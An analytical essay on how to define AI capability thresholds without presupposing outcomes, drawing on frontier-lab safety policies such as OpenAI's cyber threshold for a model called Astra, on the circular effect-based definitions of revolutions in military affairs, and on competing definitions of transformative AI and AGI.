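# Defining and measuring AI capability thresholds without presupposing the outcome

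## What a capability threshold is and what it is used for

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, fixed in advance, at which someone has to take action, such as adding safeguards, holding back a release, stopping a training run or informing a government. The companies that build the most advanced AI models write such thresholds into their safety policies. Legislators have so far mostly relied on a cruder substitute, the amount of computing power used to train a model.

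OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it can, without human help, find unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems and write working attacks on them. It also meets the threshold if it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

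The verdict determines whether OpenAI may continue developing the model and on what terms it may release it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which contains the threshold, also has a lower level called High, at which a model needs adequate safeguards before release. At Critical, it needs them during development too, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would suffice. OpenAI began to act before the verdict. In early August it could not yet rule out that Astra had reached Critical, and it paused model activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. It then delayed parts of the development and the release while it tested new protections. It released the model on 3 September, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced,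 and at first opened the most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers.

OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra's most powerful cyber tools would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses that want to repair their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that a test that misses a dangerous ability can lead to a dangerous release, while a test that is too strict holds back useful models and reduces trust in the next warning.

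### Capability and effect

A capability is what a system can do under stated conditions, whether or not anyone uses it to do so. An effect is what happens in the world once someone uses the system, such as growth, harm, a victory, or faster research.

OpenAI based its conclusion about Astra on evidence of capability alone and did not need a real attack as evidence. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed serious vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. While working on these, the model found and used two further flaws that had been unknown. Experts also tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it escaped the sandbox (the sealed-off area in which web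 pages run) and executed commands on the host machine. In the operating system, it turned an ordinary user's account into one with full control. OpenAI's framework exists to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a threshold that could be crossed only after such harm occurred would not serve that purpose.

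A capability is defined by the test conditions as well as the score. OpenAI obtained the V8 results with a special form of access, so they do not describe the default product. Its policy is to test a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, with the best available supporting software, to approximate what a determined attacker could do with it. This is an example of elicitation, the use of prompting, tools, extra training and computing time to bring out the most a model can do. OpenAI still treats its results as a lower bound because these techniques keep improving. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to persuade the model to give forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. More refusals make harm less likely but do not reduce the capability that the threshold is about.

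Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, has similarly defined a capability threshold as a "prespecified level". When a model reaches it, this signals that the risk under existing safeguards has increased and that better safeguards are needed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review of company policies, quotes this definition.

The definition pairs a capability level with an action, and someone has to set both beforehand. Without an action, the level is only a milestone. A company that picks the level after seeing the results can more easily excuse them. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight. The action can also come from outside the company. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law that would make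 it possible to block a model's training or use when its capabilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, he also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a model of heightened capability to improve future models.

### From training compute to society

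Several steps separate the building of a model from anything that society would notice:

training compute → test performance → use by someone → local result → effect on society

A threshold can be set at any step in the chain that runs from training a model to its effect on society. A developer uses computing power to train a model, which reaches some level on tests. Someone then uses the model, with a local result, such as an intruder getting into a network or a laboratory finishing a project in half the time. Many such results together, or a single very bad one, affect society.

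The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold for training compute. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The former US Executive Order 14110 required developers to report to the government above 10<sup>26</sup>. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes both figures as proxies, and Koessler and colleagues would use them only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

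In *People must remain in control of the future*, published hours after Amodei's proposal, OpenAI suggests that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, and that these thresholds should be based on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text. If *q* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, perplexity over *N* words is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *q*). A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. OpenAI does not specify a value at which developers would have to stop.

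Other thresholds are set on test performance itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors examine the developers of general-purpose systems that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks, so the threshold rises as the best systems improve. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry is set at the next link, use by someone. A model meets it by giving a person with only basic training meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, towards making a known biological or chemical threat, so the result depends on the people as well as the model. OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement is set at the local result, since it requires an impact on the company's own research equal to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

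Anthropic reportedly showed US lawmakers a draft bill in 2026. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), it would limit government action against advanced models to cases of imminent, catastrophic risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised a revision (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

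The links are loose because each step also depends on factors other than the model. Koessler and colleagues mention how many malicious actors there are, how able and willing they are to use the model, and how well society has prepared. Gekker and colleagues consider a case in which employees without security training use an AI system to attack the infrastructure they work on. If ordinary security software catches the malicious code before it does any harm, the ability to write such code will probably cause no damage in a monitored network. They therefore place the threshold higher, at the ability to write code that can spread between machines inside the network with a high probability of escaping standard defences.

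### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm that a company or a society will accept. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI risk threshold might require that a system not raise the probability of a cybercrime of a given size by more than a set number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they refer to the harm itself, but much harder to apply because there is little data from past incidents on which to base estimates. They advise setting a risk threshold first, working back to the capability at which the risk would exceed it, and then relying mainly on that capability threshold when making decisions. Companies have mostly used capability as a proxy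 for risk, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

### Three demands that pull apart

A threshold meant to guide action must meet three requirements. People must be able to apply it before the effect occurs, because safeguards take time to build and some harms are irreversible. Different assessors must reach the same answer from the same evidence. And a model that exceeds the threshold must be more likely to cause the harm or benefit the threshold was set for. Gekker and colleagues similarly say that a threshold should be reasonably convenient to measure, correspond strongly to the threat, and be easy to resolve, which means that experts agree on whether a model exceeds it. They add that disagreement over the definition does far less damage while people are still designing the test than after the results are in.

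OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity does well on timing, as the August pause shows. It is less certain that people would agree on whether the threshold has been met, because it requires success against "many" hardened systems without giving a number, and OpenAI decides by a holistic judgment of all the evidence. A number alone would not ensure agreement either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits Anthropic with a fairly precise figure for a threshold on the acceleration of AI research, but objects that the company does not indicate how it would measure that acceleration.

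OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement shows the conflict between being early and being relevant. One way to meet it, which OpenAI labels a lagging indicator, is for AI to produce a generation of model improvement in about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. Few would deny that this is relevant, but if the company waited three months to confirm the pace, it would go through about three generations of models before anyone could declare the threshold crossed. The other way, the leading indicator, is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which a company could recognise sooner, provided that its assessors agreed on what counts as superhuman.

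A developer can calculate perplexity, by contrast, as soon as a model is trained and before anyone uses it, but perplexity is only loosely related to what the model can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) also demonstrates mathematically that the model with the better perplexity is not always the more accurate one. Suppose that two models each predict ten words. Model A gives the right word a probability of 0.9 nine times and 0.0001 once, for a perplexity of about 2.8. Model B gives the right word 0.4 every time, but on four occasions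 it gives a wrong word 0.5. B's perplexity is 2.5, which is better because it is lower, but B's top guess is right only six times out of ten, while A's is right nine times.

Defining a threshold by its effects is also circular. If "transformative AI" means AI that transforms society, nobody can tell that a system qualifies until society has changed, and the claim that such systems transform society is true by definition. Writers on military revolutions had the same problem when they defined those revolutions by their results.

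## How defining military revolutions by their results became circular

A military revolution is a rapid, deep change in how armed forces fight. American writers have mostly called it a "revolution in military affairs" (RMA), and the idea dominated American defence debate for more than a decade from the early 1990s. Most analysts who adopted it defined an RMA by the jump in military effectiveness it produces, so they could not test whether RMAs produce such a jump.

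Metz and Kievit (1995), in *Strategy and the Revolution in Military Affairs*, trace the idea of a revolution in military affairs to Soviet writing of the 1970s and 1980s, above all to a series of papers by Marshal N. V. Ogarkov on the revolutionary potential of new military technologies. They remark that Ogarkov and his colleagues, as Marxists, were comfortable with the thought that revolutions drive history. American analysts at first spoke of a "military-technical revolution" but dropped the phrase when they found a purely technological view too narrow. According to Gray (2006), in *Recognizing and Understanding Revolutionary Change in Warfare*, Andrew Marshall, head of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, had brought the idea into public debate by 1993.

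The Gulf War of 1991 made the idea of a military revolution look plausible. American forces had struck Iraqi targets with great precision and at little risk to themselves, and many observers saw this as the first glimpse of a new kind of war. The idea also appealed because American strategy called for forces able to fight two regional wars at nearly the same time, while those forces were shrinking fast. Metz and Kievit describe the wish for more effectiveness at lower cost as an obsession.

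Andrew Krepinevich, a close associate of Marshall, wrote what Gray considers probably the most widely accepted detailed definition of a military revolution. In his 1994 National Interest article *Cavalry to Computer*, Krepinevich says one occurs when armed forces build new technologies into a significant number of military systems and combine them with innovative operational concepts and a changed organisation, in a way that fundamentally alters the character and conduct of conflict. He adds a test of size, saying that the revolution works by producing a dramatic increase, "often an order of magnitude or greater" (a factor of ten), in the combat potential and effectiveness of armed forces. He counts as many as ten such revolutions since the fourteenth century, from the end of heavy cavalry's dominance, brought about by English longbowmen and Swiss pikemen, to nuclear weapons.

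Half of this definition describes what armed forces do, and the other half describes the results. *The Revolution in Military Affairs* reports the Office of Net Assessment's own definition, which does not include the test of size. It requires that new technology, together with dramatic changes in doctrine and operational concepts, fundamentally alter how forces operate, but not that they operate better.

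The factor of ten is also less exact than it looks. Krepinevich does not name the quantity that has to grow. He compares the onset of a revolution to water freezing at 32 degrees Fahrenheit, and argues that people then have to change how they define and measure military effectiveness. But a tenfold increase is meaningful only if the scale stays the same before and after.

### Ten armies

In an invented example, ten armies adopt the same new system of reconnaissance drones, guided artillery and small units trained to use both. All ten go to war, each against a different enemy. Three win decisively, and the other seven lose or fight to a stalemate.

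An analyst who defines a revolution by its result finds three revolutions and three victories, so every revolution brought victory. An analyst who defines it by adoption finds ten revolutions and three victories, a success rate of three in ten. They have the same facts in front of them. If *A* stands for adopting the system and *V* for decisive victory, the second analyst has worked out

P(*V* | *A*) = 3/10,

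the share of adopters that won. The first has worked out P(*V* | *A* and *V*), the share of victorious adopters that won. That is 1 whatever happens on the battlefield, and it would still be 1 if a single army out of a thousand had succeeded.

The claim that revolutions bring victory has therefore become true by definition, so no war could count as evidence against it. A defence minister deciding whether to buy the system needs to know that the odds are three in ten. Being told that revolutions win wars makes the odds sound better but gives the minister no information about the system.

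Defining military revolutions by their results also identifies them too late to guide anyone. On the eve of the ten wars, nobody can say which armies have had a revolution, because all ten have identical equipment and training, yet three will turn out to have had one and seven will not. Chamberlain (2016), in *State, Society, and War*, accepts this delay, writing that revolutions are "seldom legible to their participants in advance" and that the superiority of new methods becomes clear only in battle. Wirtz (2023), in the Military Strategy Magazine article *A Strategist's Guide to Disruptive Innovation*, makes the delay part of the definition. He describes disruptive innovation as a novelty that changes the character of war and creates "a war-winning advantage in a future conflict", and holds that only combat can settle which innovations were successful. Force planners have to choose years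 before that, and anyone asking today whether AI is bringing a military revolution also needs an answer before then.

The seven armies that adopted the system without winning are left out of the record, which distorts the lessons people draw even if nobody claims that revolutions bring victory. Suppose that eight of the ten armies also gave junior officers more freedom to make decisions, and that the three winners were among the eight. Someone who studies only the winners will notice that all three did this and may conclude that it explains their success. In the full set, five of the eight armies that did it failed. The two that did not also failed, so the freedom may have helped, but the evidence is far weaker than three out of three suggests. A researcher can make this mistake without any formal definition by collecting famous victories and looking for what they have in common.

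To learn whether the system helped, researchers would need to count the failures among armies that adopted it and compare those armies with similar ones that kept their old methods. If three out of ten armies won decisively in both groups, the system made no visible difference. If three out of ten won decisively with the system and six out of ten did without it, the system may have done harm.

Victory is a cruder test than the one Krepinevich proposed, because an army can become far more effective and still lose if its policy was foolish or its enemy also improved. But requiring a tenfold gain in effectiveness instead of a decisive victory still selects cases by their results, since it excludes armies that made the same changes and became only slightly more effective.

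### Who saw the problem

In discussing whether military change is gradual or revolutionary, Gray writes that "there is an obvious circularity of argument threatening here". He explains that people can be sure an RMA has happened only once a new style of warfare has succeeded in battle, yet new styles do not always succeed. He adds that Krepinevich's wording "preemptively resolves the issue of desirability" by specifying that a military revolution greatly increases effectiveness. Gray thus notices both that a revolution is recognized only after it succeeds and that it is effective by definition, but he does not separate the two problems or discuss how leaving out the failures affects a sample.

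Gray also thinks the wording had practical consequences. Much of the American defence community forgot that theorists had invented the RMA as a concept and began to treat it as something real, a procedure that would surely bring dramatic benefits if the United States carried it out. He suspects that without the concept, people would have pursued the same military changes with more modest expectations.

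Scholars in the neighbouring field of military innovation have also tended to count a change as an innovation only if it made forces fight better, although in ordinary English an innovation can be a change for the worse. A 2006 survey of that field acknowledged that this "consequentialism" is problematic as a method, and noted that the field had accepted it in practice.

Other critics, writing at the end of the 1990s, argued that defining an RMA as a jump in effectiveness fits the history badly. Many changes that people accept as RMAs do not meet this definition, they said, while some periods that do meet it lack the deep shift that an RMA is supposed to involve. This objection is different from the charge of circularity and partly counts against that charge. If historians accept revolutions that did not meet the definition, in practice they recognise them by something else.

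Metz and Kievit complain that RMA analysts had concentrated on defining and describing revolutions and had no mature theory, which would have to consist of hypotheses that people can test and reject. They do not call the orthodox definition circular when they describe it, but it is easy to infer from their work that the definition itself stood in the way of such a theory. They list, as one risk of pursuing the current RMA, that it might not increase combat effectiveness against the most likely or most dangerous opponents. Read strictly, the orthodox definition leaves little room for this risk, because a change that failed to increase effectiveness would not be an RMA.

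They can state the risk because they insist that effectiveness is always relative to an enemy. In the nineteenth century, British soldiers with rifled muskets had a decisive advantage over poorly armed tribesmen. Against European armies with the same rifles, the British were worse off than before, because their superior training and discipline counted for less when the enemy could shoot back from much further away. Whether the rifle brought "a dramatic increase" in British effectiveness therefore depends on the enemy.

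Krepinevich was more careful than many who borrowed his definition. He denied that the Gulf War had been a revolution, despite the overwhelming victory, because American forces had shown no dramatic change in doctrine and no major new organisations. They had dropped some nine thousand laser-guided bombs on Southeast Asia in 1972, about as many as in the whole Gulf War. He also denied that a revolution can be recognised only after a war. Navies widely accepted the change from wooden sailing ships to steel ships with turbines and rifled guns without one, and nearly everybody saw at once that nuclear weapons had changed the character of war. He therefore treated victory as neither sufficient nor strictly necessary, but his definition still included an increase in effectiveness.

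### What a victory leaves open

Counting every case correctly does not show what caused the successes. The Gulf War, the RMA writers' favourite evidence, shows how hard it can be to identify the cause. In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) begins by rejecting both standard explanations for the war's one-sided outcome. The orthodox explanation is that the American-led Coalition won because of its own strengths, especially its advanced technology, which supposedly destroyed the Iraqis' equipment or broke their will before much close ground fighting took place. The main rival explanation is that the Iraqis lost because of weaknesses such as low morale, poor training and leadership, or inferior numbers.

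In the Institute for Defense Analyses' *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), Biddle himself attributes the result to an interaction between the two sides, which he calls a synergy. The Coalition was much more skilled, Iraqi units made serious mistakes, and new technology let the Coalition punish those mistakes far more severely than older weapons would have. Biddle does not accuse anyone of circular definition, but his argument matters here because all three explanations fit the same result but lead to different expectations for the next war. If technology alone won in 1991, it should win again against a competent enemy, but if it won by exploiting mistakes, an enemy who makes fewer of them will lose far less badly, or not at all. In the invented example, the three victorious armies might be the three that faced badly trained opponents.

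Gray finds the same difficulty in cases that the literature treats as classics. He attributes the first gains of the German offensive of March 1918 to fairly new infantry tactics, but also to an incompetent British defence and thick fog. In May 1940, he argues, the German army benefited from extraordinary blunders by the French high command and from old-fashioned infantry fighting. Krepinevich instead attributes the 1940 victory mainly to new German ideas about how to use tanks, aircraft and radios, and to an organisation flexible enough to apply them. We cannot tell from the outcome alone which of them is right. Gray calls the victories over Iraq in 1991 and 2003 "hugely overdetermined", meaning that there were more than enough causes to explain them.

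Whether a technology counts as revolutionary by its results can also depend on when one looks. The Signal (2025) describes the argument of Matthew Tattar, of the US Naval War College, that militaries copy and counter new technology so quickly that the benefit of having it first soon disappears. HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906, was meant to make all others obsolete. Krepinevich puts it in the mature phase of a naval revolution but calls its advantage ephemeral, since Germany's building programme had partly offset it by 1910. The *Introduction* (2007) to a special journal issue on information and military performance summarises the view of a historian named Lambert, who denies that the ship was revolutionary and sees an improved battleship that did the traditional job better. Someone who judged by results could have called the ship a revolution in 1907 and withdrawn the label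 a few years later, even though the ship itself had not changed.

Innovation can also make an army worse. Kuo (2022), in *Dangerous Changes*, argues that this is most likely when a state has more commitments than it has resources to meet. He sets out the steps in an earlier paper, *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation* (2021). A service with too much to do and too little money gambles on a new capability that it hopes will close the gap. To pay for it, the service cuts its traditional forces before it has clear evidence that the replacement works. It then finds it has specialised too heavily in something that cannot do the job alone. Kuo's dissertation concludes that innovation "is not a trustworthy measure of military power", and that what an army loses in the process may matter as much as what it gains.

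Kuo challenges the assumption that innovation improves effectiveness, and he treats it as one that evidence could overturn. This requires a definition of innovation that does not already include improvement. Under the older habit of defining innovation by its results, his cases of harmful innovation would have counted as failed attempts at innovation, not as evidence against the assumption.

### Attempts at repair

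Gray's remedy is to define an RMA only as "a radical change in the character or conduct of war", because he thinks every further detail gives critics something reasonable to object to. Under this definition, a radical change still qualifies if the army that made it loses the war. All ten armies in the example could therefore stay in the sample, and whether radical change brings victory becomes an open question again.

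The shorter definition is vague. Gray admits that there is no decisive test for how radical a change has to be, and he cites the historian Jeremy Black, who found no agreed criteria for measuring military change or telling when it amounts to revolution. The shorter definition also does little about the delay, because how an army conducts war becomes fully visible only when it fights one. Exercises give some indication beforehand, but Gray maintains that nobody can assess a new capability with high confidence until it has been tested in battle, and perhaps not even then.

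Another way to fix the definition is to keep the first half of Krepinevich's version and drop the second. He names four components of a military revolution: technological change, systems development, new ways of operating, and a changed organisation. An observer can look for all four in peacetime by asking whether an army has bought the equipment in quantity, rewritten its doctrine and formed new kinds of units. Krepinevich used the components this way when he denied that the Gulf War was a revolution. Other sceptics later argued similarly that the armed forces were merely putting new technology on existing platforms.

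This version makes Krepinevich's main lesson falsifiable. In 1940, he reports, British and French armoured forces were roughly equal to the German ones in size and quality, and both sides had modern aircraft and radios. Only the Germans had the operational concept and the organisation to go with them. If all four components are necessary for a large jump in effectiveness, an army without the last two, the concept and the organisation, should not achieve one, and in 1940 the Allies did not. Krepinevich therefore did consider armies that had similar means but did not succeed. He said less about armies that had all four components and still gained little, and those cases are needed to show how often the combination works.

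This definition can still depend on hindsight, because it requires the new operational concepts to be "innovative", and someone has to decide which ones are. While Germany was developing the blitzkrieg, its fast attack with tanks and aircraft, France refined its preparation for the set-piece battle "to an art form", as Metz and Kievit put it. If France had won in 1940, analysts might well have listed that refinement among the great innovations of the period. The definition is independent of the result only if people decide what counts as innovative before they know who won. It may also be too narrow, because it requires new technology. Metz and Kievit credit the Assyrians with a military revolution that needed none. Many other societies had similar weapons, and the Assyrians' advantage came from combining archers, spearmen and charioteers.

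In *Past Revolutions, Future Transformations*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Hundley (1999) defines a revolution in military affairs by its effect on what he calls core competencies, the fundamental abilities on which a set of military capabilities rests. His example of a core competency is the US Air Force's ability to detect vehicles from the air and hit them with precision weapons. A revolution makes at least one core competency of a dominant player obsolete or irrelevant, creates at least one new one in some new dimension of warfare, or does both.

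The alternatives in this definition differ in how much they depend on the result. A new competency like the one in Hundley's example can be demonstrated on a test range, with the number of vehicles, the distance and the weather specified. That comes close to a task-defined threshold, which is worded as success on stated tasks under stated conditions. Whether a rival's competency has become obsolete depends on the rival and on how the two sides would fare against each other, so judging it requires a view of the result. Gray quotes Hundley's observation that RMAs frequently give an enormous and immediate advantage to the first nation that uses them in combat. This is an empirical claim about revolutions that create a new competency, but much of it follows from the definition when a revolution makes a dominant player's competency obsolete. Gray sees some merit in Hundley's test but judges it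 too restrictive.

Michael Horowitz and Shira Pindyck tried to bring order to the definitions of military innovation, a wider category than revolution. The World's *Unmaking modern strategy* (2022) quotes their definition as changes in ways of fighting "designed to increase the ability of a military community to generate power". The word "designed" means that a change qualifies by its purpose, and whether it achieves that purpose is left for investigation. A failure can therefore be an innovation, so the definition also covers Kuo's harmful cases.

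The aircraft carrier shows the advantage of Horowitz and Pindyck's definition. The British navy created the first carrier, HMS *Furious*, in 1917. Between the wars, experiments, war games and advocacy by its own aviators led the US Navy to see that a carrier could be a mobile airfield and not merely a spotter for battleships. It became clear only during the Second World War how much it mattered that a carrier's aircraft could reach farther than a battleship's guns. Under the definition, the carrier was an innovation well before the war, so someone in 1935 could have asked whether it would prove a good one.

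Purpose, however, is hard to measure. Armed forces will describe almost any purchase or reorganisation as designed to make them stronger, particularly when they are asking for money, and the quoted wording sets no minimum size for the intended gain. The definition keeps failures in the sample, but it cannot by itself separate a revolution from routine improvement. Greenwalt, a former Pentagon official, has argued instead for a "capabilities-based" definition of defence innovation, which looks at what an organisation can do rather than what it intends. Researchers using it would still have to decide which abilities to test and how well a force has to perform.

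### The historian's defence

A definition can legitimately include results when its purpose is to classify the past. In *A Revolution in Military Affairs*, Vrey grants that historical analysis of RMAs may be largely after the fact and descriptive, but thinks the contemporary debate perhaps has to start there. Historians already know how the wars ended and have no pending decision to make, so recognizing a revolution late does no harm.

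For some questions, defining a military revolution by its results works better than defining it by the adoption of a technology. Krepinevich relates that cannon began to appear on European battlefields in significant numbers in the early fourteenth century, but besieged cities still surrendered mainly because they ran out of supplies. It was not until the 1420s that many more surrendered because artillery had wrecked their defences. By then gunmakers had lengthened the barrels, iron had become cheaper and powder stronger. Dating the artillery revolution by the adoption of cannon would place it almost a century before cannon changed the outcome of sieges. Black would give up the search for military revolutions altogether, because he thinks military change is too complex and depends too much on earlier experience. Gray, who quotes him, finds that too sceptical.

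Planners cannot use a list drawn up in this way to estimate the odds that a new attempt will succeed. The ten revolutions in Krepinevich's article are on the list partly because they greatly increased effectiveness, so their success cannot show how another attempt would turn out. Estimating the odds would also require looking at armies that tried comparable changes and gained little, which a list of revolutions defined by success leaves out. The causal claim has kept its appeal nonetheless. Krepinevich's 2023 book, which Overy (2024) reviewed in *Military Innovation on the Global Stage*, is subtitled *How Disruptive Military Innovation Determines the Fates of Great Powers*. The subtitle is true by definition if "disruptive" means that an innovation changed the fate of a great power, but if it means something an observer could have identified beforehand, testing the claim requires counting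 the failures too.

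## Definitions of transformative AI and AGI, by effect and by ability

Definitions of advanced AI divide much as definitions of military revolutions do. "Transformative AI" usually refers to a change in society, while "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) usually refers to what a system can do compared with people. Many definitions mix the two, and some that seem to describe only a machine include a condition that nobody could check until decades later. Anyone using a definition as a threshold needs to be able to apply it before the effect arrives.

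### Karnofsky's transformative AI

The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy adopted the term "transformative AI" when it was deciding how much attention to give to the risks of advanced AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it "roughly and conceptually" as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A funder wants to know how many people a development would affect and how deeply, so it made sense to base the definition on the size of the change. Open Philanthropy later published a note stressing that it meant an extremely large change, larger than what people usually mean by a "4th industrial revolution".

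Karnofsky conceded that this leaves a great deal of room for judgment, and he added a more detailed definition. AI is transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

- AI systems can do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing another technology, and people ultimately come to credit that technology as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages.
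- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology built around AI becomes the main driver of such a transition.

Only the description in terms of jobs and wages could be applied in advance. The one about scientists names an ability, but it also depends on how people later judge the effects. If an AI system designed a cheap fusion reactor in 2030 without human help, whether it had been transformative would depend on what people in 2080 thought fusion had done to the world.

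Karnofsky says that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other, though he thinks anything that meets the detailed one would "quite likely" meet the rough one too. A system that could do most jobs would meet the description about jobs, but it might transform nothing because governments forbid its use. AI might also help human scientists make discoveries that transform the world, even though it could not have done the research alone. Because his definitions allow for both cases, they leave the link between ability and effect to be settled by evidence.

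### Levels of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compare Karnofsky's rough definition with three later ones and find all of them ambiguous. Allan Dafoe's refers to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without specifying what counts as radical. Baobao Zhang and Dafoe refer to long-term impacts that may be as profound as the industrial revolution. Only Michael Horowitz defines transformative AI by ability rather than effect, as AI that can go beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. People could apply his definition early, but it covers everything between a program that plays one video game and a machine far cleverer than any human, so they could infer almost nothing about effects on society from a system meeting it.

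Their own proposal has three levels, all of which involve "practically irreversible" change, meaning change that no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try.

- *Narrowly transformative AI* could bring such change mainly to one domain, as nuclear weapons did to warfare.
- *Transformative AI* could bring it to most important aspects of life, as electricity did.
- *Radically transformative AI* could also shift the basic measures of human progress and well-being, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

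The levels help people say how large a change they mean. Two people may both call AI "transformative" without noticing that one expects it to be as important as electricity and the other as important as farming.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone deliberately write that AI has the *potential* for these changes, because nobody can be certain in advance what a system will do to society. A system can therefore qualify without having transformed anything. But they give no method for measuring potential, and it depends on more than the system. They note that whether AI surveillance permanently weakens dissent depends more on politics than on technology, so the same cameras and software would have this potential in one country but not in another. They also do not say how probable the change has to be, and if a very low probability were enough, almost any technology would qualify. Two assessors who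 had tested a system thoroughly and agreed about everything it could do might still place it on different levels.

Such questions can remain unsettled even in hindsight. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that there is no clear evidence that any single technology has caused a radical transformation on its own. Steam power is the obvious candidate for having caused the industrial revolution, but scholars still disagree about how much it contributed. A general-purpose technology also tends to raise productivity only after people have improved it and invented many other things to use with it. An assessor who waited for productivity to rise could therefore wait a long time, and would then have to work out how much of the rise came from AI.

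### Half of the world's work

Karnofsky's description in terms of jobs and wages comes closest to a usable threshold. It refers to jobs as of 2016 to keep the list fixed. If the list kept changing, people displaced by AI would move into work that AI could not do, and the share of work within its reach might fall even as the system improved.

Measuring by jobs and measuring by wages can still produce different results. Suppose an economy has ten workers, six earning 10 a day and four earning 30, so total daily wages are 180. A system that can do only the six lower-paid jobs covers 60% of jobs but 60/180, or 33%, of wages. A system that can do only the four better-paid jobs covers 40% of jobs but 120/180, or 67%, of wages. Karnofsky accepts either measure because he wants to include as many routes to a transformation as possible. If two regulators each picked a different measure, either of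 these systems would cross only one regulator's threshold.

A small change of verb can also turn this kind of definition into one by effect. In *Barnettian AGI*, a dialogue published on the Alignment Forum, a professor's test for AGI begins with whether the system can replace more than half of all jobs. If "can replace" means that the system does the work as well and as cheaply, researchers could test it before anyone is dismissed. If it means that employers would replace people, the answer also depends on labour law, trade unions and what customers will accept, and the only firm evidence would be employment statistics.

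### AGI in OpenAI's charter and its contract with Microsoft

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a definition by ability, since a system could meet it in a laboratory without anyone putting it to work. The definition doesn't specify which humans the system has to outperform, or whether "most" is measured by tasks, jobs or money.

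The charter's definition also does not limit "work" to desk work. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks when it became obvious that machines would continue to struggle with handling objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later the ability to do whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Fortune (2025) describes OpenAI's public definition as a system that can do most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks "as well or better than a human". That standard is easier to meet than the charter's because it excludes physical work such as bricklaying and lets a system qualify by matching human performance rather than exceeding it.

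Such vagueness matters more in a contract than in a mission statement, and for almost seven years a contract depended on it. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that OpenAI's 2019 agreement with Microsoft, its largest investor, defines AGI in nearly the same words as the charter. The agreement became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from announcing AGI, and until October 2025 it alone could decide when AGI had been achieved, as Fortune notes.

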